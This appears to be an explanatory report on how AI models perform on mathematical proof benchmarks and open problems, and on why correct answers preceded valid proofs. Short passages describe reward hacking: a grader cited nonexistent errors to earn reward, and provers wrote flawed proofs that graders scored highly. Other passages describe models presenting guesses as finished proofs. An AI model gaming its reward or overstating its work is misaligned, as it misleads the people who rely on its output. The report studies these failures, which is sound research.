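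The difference between GPT-6 Astra's 91% there and its 70% on First Proof isn't good evidence of a gap between answers and proofs either. The two sets of problems are different, and a system with a true success rate of 91% would solve seven or fewer out of ten problems about 5% of the time.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Graders of open problems have no known solution to consult. Two benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, therefore require an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a graph with a particular property. Most open problems don't fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be unreliable, which led Epoch AI to remove two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026. If the object doesn't exist, the task is impossible, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems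 in that set are unsolvable.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a Lean proof instead. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures covering 65 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. He selected conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. It has one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

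At launch in September, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 settled none.

One of GPT-6 Astra's two successes was on problem 74. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The problem concerns graphs in which every subgraph with n vertices can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) edges, where f grows without limit but possibly very slowly. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that, however slowly f grows, some of these graphs need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if f grows slowly enough.

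Epoch AI made additional attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. These attempts don't count towards the model's score, but they brought the total to five conjectures. The table, based on Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), includes the official attempts.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
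| 1 | Sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring nearly bipartite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given bipartite graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. Erdős asked how small the largest member N can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller N. The 2ⁿ subsets have different sums between 0 and nN, so N must be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reached 0.22002 × 2ⁿ before GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can be an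 arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Its proof doesn't yet show how large n has to be to reach a given fraction.

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, which is over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Much of the additional money went to conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never settled, including 56 that it attempted a total of 172 times.

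The Lean requirement may cause the results to understate models' mathematical ability. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain. A model that found a correct argument of this kind would have almost no chance of formalising it for $300.

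By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This total isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3% because it includes solutions from any source, regardless of cost. The solutions may also enter the training data of later models. For a fair comparison with those models, Epoch AI can exclude every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff.

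FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof both leave out much of what mathematicians do, because they give the model a precise statement to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. Most of First Proof's February questions were lemmas that a mathematician had already discovered.

### OpenAI's October release

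Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An unreleased model produced the results, which either solve a problem or make substantial progress on one. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt.

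OpenAI included Lean proofs for many of the results and promised to add more. When a result has a Lean proof, a reader has to check only that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other results need referees, because the manuscripts can contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after release.

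Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that counts only the errors found within a day, and Howlett notes that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. First Proof's 30 referees needed two days for at most 50 solutions. At that pace, they would need about 29 working days to read all 722 manuscripts, and more if the manuscripts were longer or harder than First Proof's solutions.

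OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results. The company set up a procedure for revising the papers and committed to better citations and exposition in future releases. Mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

### Successes without a denominator

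Announcements usually give the number of problems solved but not the number attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also noted that companies often don't disclose how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped, and that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

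On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection of ten results". OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that it didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. The announcement is consistent with OpenAI having tried 20 problems at $2,000 each, which would mean a 50% success rate and $4,000 per success, or 2,000 problems, which would mean a 0.5% success rate and $400,000 per success.

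OpenAI's October release includes statistics on the number of problems attempted, which is a clear improvement. A success rate based on them would still depend on how OpenAI chose the problems and what it counted as substantial progress.

A team that included the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. The system improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, so the achievement was mostly the number of problems the system could handle.

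In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) with Lean proofs. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 are formal statements, some of which are variants or parts of the same problem. The nine successes cover seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The 2.5% rate is close to GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, but the FrontierMath problems are much harder on average because Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest.

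For some purposes, the total number of attempts doesn't matter. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) treats the announced results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, which requires only one valid example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November. That result would be just as important however many attempts on other problems had failed. But someone deciding whether to spend $300 on a new problem needs to know how often such attempts succeed.

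Even a properly measured success rate applies only to problems like those in the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's problems at less than $4 each, and its pre-release version settled 3% of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős with a budget of $300 each. First Proof's problems had known proofs of at most 12 pages, and answers could be in ordinary mathematical language. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose questions that mathematicians had failed to answer, many after decades of effort, and the model had to write its answers in Lean.

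## Why correct answers came before valid proofs

In spring 2025, reasoning models matched top contestants in contests that require only a numerical answer, but most scored below 5% on the USAMO's proof problems. There are four common explanations. Training rewarded right answers regardless of the argument. Proofs are long, and one mistake can invalidate them. Proofs take a lot of work to check, so developers had little to train on. For machine-checked proofs, models were not good enough at writing Lean.

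Later results make it possible to test these explanations. The strongest evidence comes from controlled comparisons, which change only one thing. Much of the other evidence is developers' accounts of models they changed in several ways at once.

### Rewarding the final answer

With an outcome reward, a model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

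Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the shift problem, whose answer is 1. Three are valid proofs, three use the false rule that zero is always the best compact approximation, and two end in a wrong answer. The false rule also gives 1, so six attempts earn the reward and the average reward is 0.75. Each of those six scores 0.25 above the average, so training reinforces the false arguments as strongly as the valid proofs.

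A theorem like the one about the genus-one curve has no final answer, so this kind of training has to leave it out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems and adds that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs when asked to check them, even ones with obvious flaws.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, studied solutions by two models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Graduate students with contest experience judged the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review. The table covers the 146 problems that have a final answer. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

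| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Only half of the right answers had sound reasoning, and none of the right answers to IMO problems did. Guo, Yang and colleagues also warn that flawed solutions can spread, because developers train new models on solutions written by older ones. In their text, 57.7% is the share of flawed solutions in their OpenMathReasoning sample, but in their table it is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning. If the table is correct, about 42% of those right answers had flawed reasoning.

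The study doesn't show that the reward caused the flaws, because it has no comparison with the same models before the training or with a different reward. Some flawed reasoning was probably there already. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model that the researchers used as a starting point for their reward training.

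Two controlled comparisons give better evidence about the cause. One is *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), which compares an outcome reward with one that scores the whole solution against a marking scheme for the problem. The marking-scheme reward consistently gave better results. The miracle steps in the title are jumps to the right answer that bypass the reasoning. The paper links them to remembered answers, but acknowledges that the link is only a correlation and that some of the answers may have been easy to guess.

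The other comparison uses logic puzzles, where a program can check every step. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward for right answers, either alone or combined with a reward for valid steps. On the hard puzzles, adding the step reward raised Qwen3-8B's answer accuracy only from 90.3% to 92.6%, but raised the share of its steps that passed the strictest check from 57.7% to 90.2%. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, answer accuracy rose from 37.9% to 44.9% and the share of valid steps from 11.7% to 19.4%. These puzzles are much simpler than graduate mathematics, but the Qwen3-8B result strongly supports the training explanation, since the version without the step reward had nearly the same answer accuracy and far more invalid steps.

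### How answer training improves proofs

An outcome reward can also favour valid reasoning, because a valid argument is more likely to reach the right answer. Let p be the share of attempts that are valid proofs, and let g be the share of the other attempts that still end in the right answer. The average reward is p + (1 − p)g. Valid proofs score above it by

1 − p − (1 − p)g = (1 − p)(1 − g),

and the other attempts score below it by p(1 − g) on average. In the shift example, p is 3/8 and g is 3/5, so the valid proofs are 0.25 above the average and the invalid attempts are 0.15 below it. The false rule gains from training, but invalid arguments as a group lose.

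Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a more general version, in which sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer, as long as it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. They acknowledge that this condition can fail, for instance when a model has learned a bias that happens to give the right answer, and training would then reinforce the bias.

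The benefit is also limited. Suppose training removes the two wrong answers in the example and keeps the other six attempts in the same proportion. Answer accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, and proof accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50%. Every attempt now gets the same reward, so the model can learn nothing more from this problem, although half of its arguments are still invalid. Training on other problems might correct the false rule, because it gives wrong answers elsewhere.

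When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run with Qwen2.5-32B, the share of right answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its reasoning was still flawed.

They also compared the original model with a version that other researchers had trained with an outcome reward. With enough attempts at each AIME problem, the original model found as many right answers as the trained one. But when attempts counted only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that includes many physics problems. A small language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems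 by hand.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from the developers of SU-01, a model trained in stages. They measured its proofs with IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that is unrelated to the other two benchmarks called ProofBench. The table shows percentage scores after each stage.

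| Stage | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After imitating a stronger model's solutions | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After training with an outcome reward | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After training with a proof reward | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

The outcome reward raised both proof scores. The last stage raised the advanced proof score by 13 points while the answer score barely changed, as the training explanation predicts. But each stage built on the one before, and the last also had the model repair its failed proofs and revisit rare successes. Without a version that continued answer training for the same amount of time, the table can't show how much of the final gain came from the proof reward.

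### Mistakes in long arguments

A proof is valid only if all its steps are sound. If each step is sound with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, a 20-step proof is valid with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and a 100-step proof with probability about 13%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses a well-known version of this argument for individual tokens. With an error rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors, and much longer outputs would almost always contain one.

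Current models don't behave like this. SU-01's first drafts for the 2026 USAMO had a median length of 106,000 tokens. At that error rate, drafts this long would be practically certain to fail, yet the model got full marks on two of the six problems even without a harness. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay*, most tokens carry very little risk of error because the grammar and the preceding text constrain them, and most of the risk lies in a small number of key choices. Models also go back and correct their own mistakes.

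Errors aren't independent either. A mistake stays in the text that the model is continuing, so it can lead to others. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple formula in which every earlier error raises the risk of the next, but does not fit the formula to data. For a given number of wrong steps, more proofs are valid when the errors cluster in the same proofs. Suppose that 2% of steps are wrong, as before, but that each faulty 20-step proof has four wrong steps. Proofs then average 0.4 wrong steps, so one in ten is faulty and 90% are valid, compared with 67% if errors were independent.

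The risk of an error at each step also depends on the context. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make an invalid inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when shown it on its own. This partly supports the length explanation, since the models can recognise the mistake but fail to avoid it during a longer task.

Correct answers came before valid proofs because an answer can be right even when a step behind it is wrong. The step may not affect the result, two errors may cancel, or the solver may have guessed the answer before trying to justify it. If 67% of a model's arguments are valid and half of the invalid ones still end in the right answer, its answer accuracy is 83.5%. The length of proofs alone doesn't explain the gap, because finding an answer can take just as many steps.

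Many proofs fail because the model never had a sound argument, though length probably explains some failures. Solutions in the *Right Is Not Enough* dataset had only about five steps on average, and the main error in 94% of the flawed ones was a guess or a logical fallacy. GPT-5.5's failures on ProverBench also included very few miscalculations.

### The cost of checking proofs

A program can check a final answer with very little computation, but until recently only people could grade a written proof reliably. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training a model in NVIDIA's Nemotron family on batches of 2,048 attempts, 16 for each of 128 problems. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus needed four weeks to grade fewer proofs than three such batches would contain.

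One solution is to train an automatic grader on human grades, as Kong and colleagues did for ProverBench. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Open Proof Corpus, and it judged proofs with 88.1% accuracy, almost matching GPT-5. A few thousand human grades can therefore produce a grader that is small enough to use in training.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out that when a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the rewards are the same and it learns nothing, so even a good grader doesn't help. Nemotron's developers avoided this by keeping only the problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which left 9,597 problems. In early 2025, most models would have failed nearly every attempt at a USAMO problem, so developers would have had to start with easier proofs.

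Without checking, models also produced fewer valid proofs than they were capable of. In another experiment on the Open Proof Corpus, a single attempt at each problem produced a valid proof 26% of the time. When a language model ranked several attempts at each problem, the top-ranked proof was valid 47% of the time. Simpler selection methods reached 36%. The same model wrote the proofs in each case, so the whole gain came from better selection, which strongly supports the checking explanation.

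### Unfamiliar formal languages

Lack of experience with Lean can explain failures only on machine-checked proofs. It was a plausible explanation in 2025, because general-purpose models struggled with Lean while writing many valid proofs in ordinary language. Wrong Mathlib names were also among the most common errors on MA-ProofBench. But developers rarely disclose how much Lean code is in their training data, so the explanation is hard to test directly.

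Memory matters less when a model can use tools. On AutoformBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost none of the single-gap tasks in one pass but most of them when it could test and revise its code, although its knowledge of Lean was the same in both cases.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed the library, since their logic problems require no outside definitions. Their checker also ignores small slips in notation and finds the first real mistake. Models still failed many of the tasks, and they often had a good overall plan but carried it out badly. Unfamiliar names therefore can't be the only reason models fail at formal proofs.

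Lean also helps with training because it checks the whole argument automatically. Developers can reward only the proofs that Lean accepts, which is much stricter than rewarding right answers. *Reap* (2026) reports that repeated training of this kind raised a model's score on miniF2F, a set of contest problems in Lean, from 134 problems solved to 191, with eight attempts per problem. The model's success rate for single attempts at its training problems rose from 19% to 45% over the first four rounds. These figures come from the developers and lack a control group, but they suggest that models can quickly learn to write formal proofs when checking takes little effort.

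Lean can also show where a proof fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that uses this information to reward individual tactics as well as complete proofs.

### The olympiad gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points at the IMO, exactly the cutoff for gold. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard by searching for formal proofs, which took a great deal of computing. Google's 2025 model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, worked entirely in natural language. Formal systems also improved, and Shao and colleagues note that one, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems in Lean.

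The gold medals showed that a language model could write long, valid proofs without a proof assistant. They provide little evidence about which explanation was right, because the companies have disclosed little about how they trained such systems (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, *QED-Nano*, 2026). Models with published training methods provide more evidence.

### Training on graded proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained with a grader instead of an answer key. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, and experts graded a sample of a model's attempts. They gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then trained the grader to predict these scores.

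The first version of the grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and citing errors that didn't exist. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the cited errors were real, and included its assessment in the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's explanations, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed just as accurate.

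The proof writer then had to produce a proof and an evaluation of that proof. Its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the evaluation).

A valid proof with an accurate self-evaluation earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the self-evaluation identifies the failure, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for reporting a failed proof, which may be one reason why most models in the Open Proof Corpus almost never did so.

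As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team ran the grader on each new proof many times, used the second model to confirm any errors, and turned the results into new training labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human graders entirely.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs. But the model used a lot of computing on the hardest problems, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train an otherwise identical model on answers alone, so it's unclear how much of the performance came from the proof reward and how much from the search.

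The separate stages are easier to see in QED-Nano, a model with only 4 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it on about 5,000 olympiad problems, with a language model grading its proofs out of 7. The table shows scores as percentages, with the ProofBench by Ma and colleagues in the middle column.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench (Ma et al.) | Final answers |
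|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training on graded proofs | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation, so a model can improve a great deal just from good examples. Training on graded proofs added almost 12 points on the other proof benchmark and 10 points to the answer score, although it included no answer-only questions. Finding answers and writing proofs evidently require many of the same skills, and training on either can improve both.

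A model can also exploit a proof reward by learning to write flawed proofs that the grader scores highly. SU-01's developers replaced malformed outputs before grading so that the model couldn't gain from confusing the grader. For QED-Nano, an experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of this exploitation, although the automatic grader's scores were sometimes slightly too high. On one 2025 IMO problem, the evaluator rejected a long calculation that the grader had scored much higher.

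### Repeated checking

A harness can have a model check and revise its proof several times before submitting it. Since the model stays the same, any improvement comes from the extra checking and revising. Qu and colleagues compared four ways of running QED-Nano on IMO-ProofBench.

| Method | Score | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 40.0% | 94,000 |
| Summarise progress and continue | 44.0% | 237,000 |
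| Alternate between writing and checking | 54.0% | 1,606,000 |
| Combine several parallel attempts | 56.9% | 2,046,000 |

The last two methods used 17 and 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of more computation. It does count against the simple argument that more writing means more mistakes.

SU-01 also improved with repeated checking. Its harness prompts for a list of errors in each draft, has the model repair them, and repeats this until the proof passes consistently or the budget runs out. With the harness, the model's score on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 38.1% to 49.5%. Its score rose from 21 to 35 points on the 2025 IMO and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO. The size of these last two gains is less certain because a program graded the solutions produced without the harness, while experts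 graded those produced with it.

Repeated checking worked much better here than telling older models to check each step, which had barely helped. Training probably made a difference. Before Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer to evaluate itself, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. But special training isn't always necessary. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reached gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems by putting existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into a similar harness. According to Li and colleagues, a single attempt by such a model, or even the best of many attempts, can be far worse than the harness's result.

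### Whether language models have a fixed limit

None of these results shows a fixed limit on language models' ability to write proofs. The training and checking explanations together have the best support, and they are closely related. Developers usually trained models to produce correct answers, largely because answers were easy to check, and they have since changed their methods. Lack of experience with Lean was also an obstacle, but the 99% and 100% scores on Vals AI's ProofBench show that it was temporary.

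Only the length argument could imply a permanent limit, because a long enough proof will almost certainly fail if every step has some minimum chance of an uncorrected error. But if a checker catches 90% of bad steps and the model repairs them, an error rate of 2% per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance that a 100-step proof is valid rises from 13% to 82%. The improvement is smaller if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the writer, as language models often do when they check proofs. The proof checker Lean avoids this problem, so a model can use it to keep revising until every step passes.

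Models still failed at some proofs when researchers last tested them, including the hardest tasks by Arkoudas and Batzoglou. These failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the best model's score on the USAMO rose from about 30% in 2025 to 95% a year later.

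## Whether a valid proof is evidence of reasoning

Models now write many more valid proofs than they did in early 2025, but people still disagree about whether a model that writes one is reasoning. Part of the disagreement is about the word. Evaluators use "genuine reasoning" for at least four different things:

- Validity: every step of the argument follows from what came before. Vals AI has this in mind when it describes ProofBench as a test of whether models can stay logically correct across chains of reasoning.
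- Derivation: the model worked out the result and did not recall it.
- Robustness: the model still succeeds when someone rewords the problem or changes its details.
- Discernment: the model can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Soohak and BrokenMath test a related ability with flawed problems and false theorems.

A system can output valid proofs without deriving them. For example, a program that stores every theorem in Mathlib with its proof can print any of those proofs on request, and every proof it prints will be valid. A system can also check proofs without being able to find them. Lean's kernel reliably distinguishes valid formal proofs from invalid ones, but it can't search for a proof itself.

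Robustness also depends on how the problem is changed. One example is the theorem that ChatGPT wrongly "disproved" in 2023, that if A and B are compact, then so is A + B. In the short standard proof, the set of pairs (a, b) is compact and addition is continuous, so A + B is compact because continuous functions send compact sets to compact sets. A model that has memorised this proof may well recognise the theorem when it is reworded.

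But if "compact" is replaced with "closed", the theorem is false. On the real line, the whole numbers form a closed set, and so do the whole-number multiples of √2. Their sum comes arbitrarily close to every real number without containing all of them, so it isn't closed. A model that gives the familiar proof with "closed" in place of "compact" has handled a change in wording, but not one that affects whether the theorem is true.

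### The argument from invalid proofs

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, April 2025) made a sceptical argument, testing five models with 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators, all former national olympiad medallists or people who held or were working towards a relevant PhD, graded the solutions. DeepSeek's R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct.

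The researchers then tested the models as judges. For problems that models had failed, they paired a solution containing an obvious fallacy with a correct one from the website Art of Problem Solving. In one test, a model judged each solution separately. In the other, it saw both and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would score 50%. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Right final answers | Right answers with a correct solution | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct solution picked from a pair |
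|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 63.2 | 0 | 48 | 43 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8 | 0 | 52 | 50 | 49 |
| o1 | 30.8 | 12.5 | 31 | 39 | 50 |
| o1-mini | 35.0 | 0 | 36 | 45 | 46 |
| o3-mini | 48.3 | 14.3 | 26 | 31 | 52 |

Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the models relied on heuristics, shortcuts and educated guesses instead of sound reasoning, because they gave right answers with invalid proofs and could barely tell good proofs from bad ones. The types of error fit this conclusion. Trial and error and generalising from a few examples were more common on problems with a final answer, where a guess can produce the right answer. On the other problems, models more often invented facts or proposed a method without justifying it.

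The premise about right answers was true of these models on these problems, though the numbers may be small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 1 correct solution among 8 right answers for o1, and 2 among 14 for o3-mini. None of R1's right answers came with a correct solution, yet it did produce some fully correct solutions. These must all have been to problems without a final answer, where it had no answer to guess.

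Later models did much better, and the premise no longer describes the best of them on olympiad problems. In the Open Proof Corpus, about two-thirds of o3's right answers and nine-tenths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came with valid proofs, although most of those problems were easier. By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on a new IMO.

The premise about judging has also weakened, though not as much. GPT-5 agreed with human verdicts on contest proofs about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. On QEDBench's university proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decisions about 82% of the time, well above chance.

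Some of the remaining mistakes are serious. One algebra problem in QEDBench was to prove a false statement. Some models' "proofs" relied on the polynomials in x and y forming a principal ideal domain, a ring in which every ideal has a single generator. These polynomials are a standard example of a ring that is not a principal ideal domain, since no single polynomial generates the ideal of polynomials with zero constant term. The human experts gave these proofs 0 out of 1, but Gonzalez and colleagues report that nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9.

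The judging test in *Brains vs. Bytes* may have measured something besides correctness. o1, o1-mini and o3-mini accepted flawed solutions 5 to 9 percentage points more often than correct ones. Other models had written the flawed solutions and people had written the correct ones, so if the gap isn't noise, the judges may have preferred the models' style or penalised people for skipping steps.

Even if both premises were still true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A solver who reasons well on easier problems and guesses on the hardest ones would get the same scores. Most adults would do no better than R1 on the IMO shortlist, but that doesn't mean they can't reason.

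Human experts also accept bad arguments. Steiner's proofs about the circle had a gap. When mathematicians graded the same research-level solutions for IMProofBench, they agreed only two-thirds of the time on whether a solution contained incorrect logic. Mahdavi and colleagues give no human scores for their two judging tests, so it's unclear how far below people the models scored.

Mathematicians also guess patterns before they prove them, so guessing isn't a sign of poor reasoning. But a competent mathematician usually knows whether a result is still a guess, while most models in 2025 presented guesses as finished proofs. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger as a claim that models are poor at telling guesses from proofs than as a claim that they never derive anything.

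### The argument from new theorems

The proofs of open problems in 2026 seem to support the opposite argument, that a model that produces a valid proof of a new theorem must have reasoned its way to it, because there was no existing proof to copy.

How strong this evidence is depends on how likely the proof would be without any derivation. In terms of odds,

odds after the proof = odds before × P(valid proof | model can derive it) / P(valid proof | model can only recall it).

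A valid proof of a new theorem is much stronger evidence of reasoning than a valid proof of an old one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds are even that a model can derive results rather than only recall them. For a famous textbook theorem, a model that can derive results might give a valid proof 90% of the time, and one that can only recall them 80% of the time, so a valid proof moves the odds to just 9 to 8 in favor of derivation. For an unpublished theorem, the two probabilities might be 50% and 1%, so a valid proof moves the odds to 50 to 1.

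It is hard to know whether a theorem is new, because someone may have proved it in different notation or proved a more general result that implies it. First Proof uses problems with unpublished solutions, and *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues) takes research-level questions from recent papers, partly because of contamination in older benchmarks. Both approaches make it much less likely that a model has seen the solution, but an older paper could still contain the key argument. The questions in *LiveMathematicianBench* are also multiple-choice, so a model can sometimes eliminate options without a proof.

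A model that has seen a solution may still be unable to reproduce it. Mahdavi and colleagues think the models they tested had probably trained on IMO shortlist problems, which are famous and widely available, but the models still failed almost all of them.

A model could also prove a new theorem by combining known methods. For example, the proof about the shift operator combines two standard facts, neither of which is about distances to compact operators. Most of a student's work on a proof, and much of a researcher's, is choosing facts, checking that they apply and fitting them together. Combining known methods fails to count as reasoning only if reasoning requires a new method, a standard most people rarely meet.

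Whether a model can do more than combine known methods matters for predicting what it can do next, since a model that only combines them may be stuck when none of them works. The IMO's selection committee looks for problems with original ideas, and Mahdavi and colleagues used the IMO shortlist partly because standard methods don't solve its problems. The high IMO scores of 2026 are therefore some evidence that models can do more than combine known methods.

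Brute-force search is a better counterexample in principle. A program could list every possible text in order of length and have Lean check each one. It would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one in Lean. The proof would be valid, the theorem could be new, and the program would have recalled nothing, but few people would say it had reasoned. So a valid proof of a new theorem doesn't strictly show that whatever produced it reasoned.

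In practice, blind search can find only very short proofs. With 30 options at each step, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible 20-step proofs. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10 trillion years. A model that finds such a proof in a few attempts must be choosing most of its steps well.

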